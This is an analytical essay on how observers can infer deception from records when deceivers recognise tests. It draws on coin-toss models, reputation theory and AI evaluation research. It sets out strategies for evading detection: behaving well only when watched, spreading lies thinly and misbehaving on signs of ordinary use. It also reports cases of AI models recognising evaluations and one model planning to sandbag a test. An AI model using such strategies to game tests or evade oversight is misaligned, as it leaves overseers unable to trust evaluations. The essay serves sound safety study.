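Varied scenarios and well-chosen controls reduce an observer's own errors, but they don't help against a deceiver who behaves honestly because she thinks someone is watching. Suppose a player would normally cheat at c = 0.5, but she guesses that the experimenter is studying dishonesty, so she reports every toss truthfully. She reports a win with probability 1/2, as an honest player does, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.5 = 1 and adds ln 1 = 0 to the log-odds. If the observer's suspicion was 10% at the start, it should still be 10% after a million tosses.

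An observer who overlooks this possibility will become far too confident. If she tests for c = 0.5 and assumes that cheats always cheat, her average log-odds after 100 truthful reports correspond to a probability of about one in 16 million.

### Passing every test

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that wants to know whether its AI coding assistant would deliberately write insecure code. The company thinks this is as likely as not, and runs 1,000 tests. If a malicious assistant would write insecure code 1% of the time regardless of the setting, 1,000 clean tests would cut the probability that the assistant is malicious to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a malicious assistant could recognise every test and cared only about what happened after its release, it would pass them all, so the clean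 results would leave the probability at 50%.

Other products have behaved differently in tests than in normal use. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and switched the cars to a cleaner mode during them. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing, but a firmware update with a delayed effect made the printers reject them months later.

Mimicry doesn't require intent. Kovařík and colleagues also describe an experiment with simulated organisms in which researchers tried to prevent fast reproduction by checking reproduction rates during certain episodes. The organisms evolved to reproduce fast at all other times, so the checks were no more informative than if the organisms had meant to deceive the researchers.

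A likelihood ratio of 1 requires the deceiver to copy the whole pattern of honest behaviour, including its randomness. A player who makes up her reports and claims exactly 50 wins in every hundred tosses matches the honest average but not the variation. An honest player gets exactly 50 wins in only 8% of such sets, and would do so ten times in a row about once in 100 billion attempts. A deceiver can avoid producing this evidence by telling the truth while watched, which is easier than faking an honest record.

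### Recognising some of the tests

Most deceivers will recognise some tests and miss others. Suppose a deceiver would slip on 1% of occasions but recognises 90% of them as tests and behaves perfectly on those. Her slip rate falls to 0.1%, and the likelihood ratio of 300 clean occasions is 0.999^300, or about 0.74. These occasions lower an observer's suspicion of her from 10% to only about 7.6%, compared with 0.5% if she recognised none of them as tests. To lower it to 1%, the observer would need about 2,400 clean occasions instead of 240.

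That calculation assumes that the deceiver recognises each test independently of the others. If the tests resemble one another, she may recognise all of them or none.

| Tests the deceiver recognises | Suspicion after 300 clean tests | After 3,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | Almost zero |
| 90%, each independently | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| All with 90% probability, otherwise none | 9.1% | 9.1% |
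| All | 10% | 10% |

In the third row, the clean tests quickly rule out a deceiver who recognised none of them but give no evidence against one who recognised them all, so suspicion cannot fall below 9.1%. A new kind of test would be more useful here than another 2,700 of the same kind.

The deceiver may also have to act when she is unsure whether she is being tested. Kovařík and colleagues discuss a model in which each occasion contains an unmistakable sign that it is a test, an unmistakable sign that it is ordinary use, or no sign. An AI with no memory of earlier occasions decides what to do in each case. Its best choice is to behave well when it sees a sign of a test and misbehave when it sees a sign of ordinary use. When it sees no sign, its best choice depends on which kind of sign is more common.

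If ordinary use often contains signs that tests cannot reproduce, the AI can misbehave only when it sees one. It then passes every test, however many are run. If tests often contain recognisable signs but ordinary use does not, an occasion without a sign is probably ordinary use and may be the AI's best opportunity to misbehave. Some tests also lack a sign, so an AI that misbehaves on such occasions can be caught, and more tests can help. Removing the signs of a test is therefore not enough if the AI can still recognise ordinary use.

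### What a clean test does to suspicion

Passing a test can make an AI system more likely to be a skilled deceiver, even though it makes the system less likely to be a deceiver of any kind. Suppose a system is equally likely to be honest and pass the test, a clumsy deceiver that the test will catch, or a skilled deceiver that the test will miss. A pass rules out the clumsy deceiver, so the probability of a skilled deceiver rises from one third to one half, while the total probability of deception falls from two thirds to one half.

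| | Before the test | After a clean test | After a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Clumsy deceiver | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Skilled deceiver | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Either kind of deceiver | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

Passing the test rules out a clumsy deceiver, which raises the probability of a skilled deceiver from 1/3 to 1/2. It raises the probability of honesty by the same amount, so the overall probability of deception falls from 2/3 to 1/2. A pass and a failure cannot both be evidence of deception, because the probabilities after each result, weighted by how likely that result is, must average to the probability before the test. Here the test has a one-in-three chance of raising the probability of deception to 1 and a two-in-three chance of lowering it to 1/2, which averages to the original 2/3.

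An observer who worries only about skilled deceivers has good reason to worry more after a clean test, but how much more depends on how common clumsy deceivers were. If 90% of systems are honest, 9% are clumsy deceivers and 1% are skilled ones, a clean test raises the probability of a skilled deceiver from 1% to only 1.1%.

A clean record is evidence of deception if honest agents would have made more mistakes. Suppose honest agents make a visible mistake on 2% of occasions, while deceivers are careful never to make one. After 100 flawless occasions, the likelihood ratio in favour of deception is 1/0.98^100, or about 7.5, which raises the probability of deception from 10% to about 46%. The observer needs to know the honest error rate to make this argument, or she will accuse honest people who are careful.

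### Spreading lies thinly

A deceiver who tells the truth whenever she is watched gives up everything she could have gained by lying at those times. She could instead keep lying, but less often in a longer record. For a small cheat rate c, each toss adds an average of about c²/2 to the log-odds, so n tosses add about nc²/2. If she knows how long the record will be and sets c = 1/√n, the total is

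n × (1/√n)² / 2 = 1/2.

She lies on a share c/2 of her tosses, so the expected number of lies is n × c/2 = √n/2.

| Tosses | Cheat rate | Expected number of lies | Average total evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 500 | 0.5 |

Half a log unit of evidence raises a 10% suspicion to only about 15%. The lies are hard to detect because they add √n/2 wins to her record over n tosses, which is one standard deviation of an honest player's number of wins. A test with a 5% false positive rate would catch about 26% of such cheats, whether it used a hundred tosses or a million.

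A longer record therefore forces a cautious deceiver to lie on a smaller share of occasions, but it does not force her to stop. In the table, the share of tosses with a lie falls from 5% to 0.05%, while the number of lies rises from 5 to 500. A million tosses give the observer considerable protection if she cares about the average accuracy of the reports, but very little if a single lie could ruin her.

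A greedier cheat is more likely to be caught. If she tells 100 lies in 10,000 tosses, her surplus is two standard deviations and the 5% test catches her about 64% of the time. With 150 lies, that rises to about 91%.

A deceiver who keeps a fixed cheat rate also has to judge the length of the record correctly. If she chooses her rate for 10,000 tosses and the observer continues to a million, the average evidence grows from 0.5 to 50 log units. She can avoid this by lying less and less often as the record grows. For example, if her cheat rate on toss t is 0.4/t^0.6, the average total evidence never reaches half a log unit, even against an observer who knows the formula. She still tells about 20 lies in the first 10,000 tosses and 125 in the first million, and the total grows without limit. However, she tells many fewer lies than she safely could if she knew when the record would end.

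### Differences a deceiver cannot fake

A deceiver can mimic an honest agent only if it can produce everything that an honest agent can. *Distinguishing Distributions When Samples Are Strategically Transformed* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2019) works out when an observer can separate good agents from bad ones who alter their evidence to look good. In the paper's model, each agent privately receives a series of samples and converts each into a signal that the observer sees. Only certain conversions are possible, and good and bad agents draw their samples from different distributions.

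Their example is a university that wants to hire a strong applied researcher and looks only at where candidates publish. A theory conference accepts ideas with theoretical value, an applied conference accepts ideas with practical value, and a general conference accepts either kind. Half of the strong applied researcher's ideas have both kinds of value, 40% have only practical value and 10% have only theoretical value. A strong theorist who wants the same job also has both kinds of value in half of their ideas, but 10% have only practical value and 40% have only theoretical value.

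If the applied researcher sends everything to the general conference, the theorist can do the same, and the university can't tell them apart however many papers it counts. But she can send 90% of her ideas to the applied conference, while he can send only 60% of his, so a university that counts papers there will eventually tell them apart. If it counted papers at the theory conference instead, the theorist would look better, by 90% to 60%.

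Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer prove that this kind of gap is what matters in general. The observer looks for a set of signals that the good agent can produce more often than the bad agent, even when both try as hard as they can. Let ε be the largest such gap. If ε is zero, the bad agent can always copy the good one, and a longer record never helps. If ε is positive, the observer can keep both error rates at or below δ with

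T = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε²

samples. In the hiring example ε is 0.3, so 67 ideas are enough for error rates of 5%. If the gap were 0.1, about 600 would be enough. No method can do fundamentally better, because the number required always grows in proportion to 1/ε².

This result holds even if the bad agent adjusts each signal based on earlier ones. It assumes that the samples are independent, that their rates never change, and that the observer knows the rates and the possible conversions. The observer also has to announce her rule and stick to it, so that good agents know how to distinguish themselves. Working out whether a gap exists can be computationally very hard when there are many kinds of sample and signal.

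In the coin game, ε is zero because a cheat's real tosses are as good as an honest player's, and she can report them truthfully if she chooses. Players differ in what they are willing to do, and a player who controls her reports can hide that difference. The theorem is more useful against someone who claims a skill or source of information she doesn't have, because she can't produce results that depend on it.

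### Reputation and the temptation to cheat

So far the deceiver has wanted only to avoid detection. Economists who study reputation also consider what she gains from being trusted, and when she would use that trust. In each period of a standard example, a firm chooses high or low effort and a new customer decides how much to rely on it. Most firms are opportunists that would choose low effort to save money if customers trusted them anyway. Customers think there is some chance μ that this firm is a committed type, which always chooses high effort.

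An opportunist can earn trust by copying the committed type. Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, used relative entropy to limit how long this can take, and Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, give a short version of the proof. The customers' forecast is a weighted average over the possible types, and the committed type has weight μ. Their forecast therefore gives any record at least μ times the probability that the committed type gives it. If the firm always behaves like the committed type, the errors in the customers' successive forecasts, measured as relative entropy, add up on average to at most

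−ln μ.

Suppose customers initially see a 1% chance that the firm is committed. Their total error cannot exceed 4.6 log units. If customers can see past effort directly, a customer who thinks high effort is no more likely than low effort makes an error of at least 0.69, so this can happen in at most six periods. If customers see only a signal that is right two thirds of the time, the same belief produces an error of at least about 0.057, so the average number of such periods is at most about 81.

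The bound applies to both a committed firm and a perfect mimic. Customers learn from the record how the firm will behave if it carries on as before, but not necessarily its type. The proof assumes that customers update by Bayes' rule and start with a nonzero probability that the firm is the committed type. To profit, the mimic must also be patient enough to accept a period of distrust.

In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) proved that an opportunist will not keep up the imitation for ever if customers see only noisy signals of its effort. In any Nash equilibrium, customers eventually become practically certain that it is an opportunist.

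The firm is tempted to make a low effort because customers see only noisy signals of what it does. Suppose customers are 99.9% sure that it is committed, and a bad signal is twice as likely after low effort as after high effort. Even if they knew that an opportunist would make a low effort this time, one bad signal would lower their confidence only to 99.8%. A single lapse therefore does almost no harm to the firm's reputation. The same is true of the next lapse, but enough of them will reveal that the firm is an opportunist. If customers could see its effort perfectly, the first lapse would expose it, and the fear of this could keep it honest indefinitely.

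Cripps and colleagues make three main assumptions. First, every signal must be possible whatever the firm does, so no single signal proves what the firm did. Second, over a long enough record, it must be possible to work out any fixed pattern of effort from how often each signal appears. Third, customers must have a single best response to the committed type, and an opportunist facing that response must prefer to behave differently from the committed type.

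The theorem is consistent with the example of the player who lowers her cheat rate so fast that she is never exposed, because it concerns only what an opportunist would choose. A deceiver who is content with ever smaller gains could keep her secret that way. The opportunist values present gains more than distant ones, so once customers trust it and one lapse hardly matters, it does better by cheating more than such a schedule allows.

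The theorem also puts no limit on how long the imitation lasts, so it may outlast any record that an observer can collect. The theorem assumes that the firm's type never changes and that the temptation is the same in every period. It doesn't cover a fraudster who behaves well for ten years in order to steal once, because she doesn't lapse before the theft. Cripps and colleagues point out that reputations can last if the firm's type can change, because customers then never finish learning about it.

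### AI models that recognise tests

Some AI models can often tell when researchers are testing them. *Evaluation Awareness*, published by the policy research institute IAPS, cites UK AI Security Institute tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 disclosed that awareness in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for its predecessor. An observer who relied on the models' own remarks about being tested would have wrongly concluded that they were recognising tests less often.

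If a deceptive model behaved perfectly on a random 80% of tests and slipped on 1% of the rest, 300 clean tests would lower a 10% suspicion of deception only to about 5.7%. The 80% figure does not show that Opus 4.6 behaves this way, since a model can recognise a test and still act as it would elsewhere. A recognition rate is also hard to interpret without the rate at which the model mistakes ordinary requests for tests. A model that called everything a test would identify every evaluation correctly but could not distinguish evaluations from ordinary use.

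Some evidence suggests that AI models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In an early case described by Kovařík and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet planned to give wrong answers on a biology test because a high score would have prevented its release. It then reasoned that this was probably a test of its ethics and submitted the correct answers. Someone who saw only the answers would have found no sign of deception. OpenAI has also stated that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of behavioural alignment tests.

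A more direct way to measure the effect is to alter the model's internal activity so that it is less inclined to treat a situation as a test. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a report of such an experiment from a model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, to a rate above Claude Opus 4.5's but below Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and random alterations had much smaller effects. The model's ordinary test results therefore probably made it look somewhat better behaved than it was. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the model may still have recognised some tests, or the alteration may have changed something else that affects behaviour.

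OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. It advises readers to weigh such results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

### Checks that a deceiver cannot foresee

An observer can keep an agent from recognising when it is being checked by choosing what to check after the agent has acted. Suppose a hidden camera films every coin toss, and the experimenter picks 1% of the recordings at random once all the reports are in. A player who told 50 lies in 10,000 tosses has about a 40% chance of being caught in at least one. If she told 500 lies in a million tosses, the chance is over 99%. Her reports alone would be equally weak evidence in both cases, but with random checks each lie has a 1% chance of being caught. About 300 lies are enough for a 95% chance of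 detection, regardless of the number of honest reports.

Tests that look exactly like ordinary use have a similar effect. In another version of the coding example, the AI cannot tell the two apart, so it has to misbehave at the same rate in both. The company releases it only if all 1,000 tests are clean. If the AI gains nothing from honest work, its best strategy is to misbehave about once in 1,000 occasions. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and if released it will write insecure code about ten times in 10,000 uses.

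A company that initially thought deception was 50% likely should still think it about 27% likely after 1,000 clean tests. With 10,000 tests, the AI would lower its rate of insecure programs to about one in 10,000, and the 37% and 27% figures would not change. The expected number of insecure programs after release would fall from ten to one. More tests would therefore limit the damage from this kind of deceiver, but the company would learn no more about its motives.

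The result is sensitive to what the AI wants. By the same formula, if the AI values honest work after release more than about a thousandth as much as misbehaviour, its best strategy is never to misbehave. If it would rather not be released than work honestly, it must take larger risks, and the tests will probably catch it.

Kovařík and colleagues warn against concluding that a large enough set of tests could make any AI safe. The AI may find a sign of ordinary use that no test contains, or a harmful act that the company would not recognise as harmful. Random checks depend on similar assumptions, namely that the agent cannot predict what will be checked or change the evidence afterwards, and that the checker can recognise a lie.

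### Records from ordinary use

The observer can also use records of the agent's normal work, which contain no staged tests for it to recognise and cover the situations she cares about. Their main weakness is that the observer usually doesn't know the truth in each case, whereas the designer of a test does. The agent may also behave well because it knows that people review its normal work.

Ordinary records can also miss rare opportunities to deceive. If a deceiver waits for a situation that arises once in 10,000 occasions, the observer needs about 30,000 records for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Any deception in those records has already affected real people, so this method suits cases where early mistakes are tolerable.

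An observer can compare records of ordinary use with records of tests to see whether the agent behaves differently in the two settings. Suppose the observer reviews 1,000 of each and finds ten deceptive acts, all in ordinary use. If the agent were equally likely to deceive in either setting, the chance of all ten occurring in ordinary use would be about 1 in 1,000. This comparison requires that the agent face similar temptations in both settings and that the observer be equally good at spotting deception in both.

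### Testing ability instead of conduct

Researchers can also ask whether an agent would be able to deceive them if it tried. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues instructed AI models to carry out secret tasks under supervision, and tested whether the models could understand and use their own circumstances. They argue that a model that does badly enough on either kind of test is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through covert scheming, whatever its goals. Models from 2025 passed two of the five stealth challenges and three of the eleven on situational awareness.

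The number of observations still matters here for measuring a model's ability. Each model attempted each challenge 50 times. No model succeeded in one of the challenges, so by the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on each model's success rate under the same conditions is about 6%. Models did pass a challenge in which the monitor always checked the same kinds of email, which is another reason to choose checks at random.

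This argument depends on the assumptions that severe harm requires the abilities tested, that supervision in real use is at least as strong as for human employees, and that the researchers have drawn out the model's full abilities. It also has to be made again as models improve. Phuong and colleagues apply each result only to the model they tested and its immediate successors, so their 2025 results are not evidence about the models of late 2026.

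Kovařík and colleagues note that tests of a strategic AI can show that it has at least a certain level of ability but cannot rule out more, because it may be underperforming on purpose. Researchers could check for this by slightly impairing the model and repeating the test, since damage should not improve a real ability. A higher score would suggest that the model had been holding back. An unchanged or lower score would be harder to interpret, because a capable enough model might expect this check as well.
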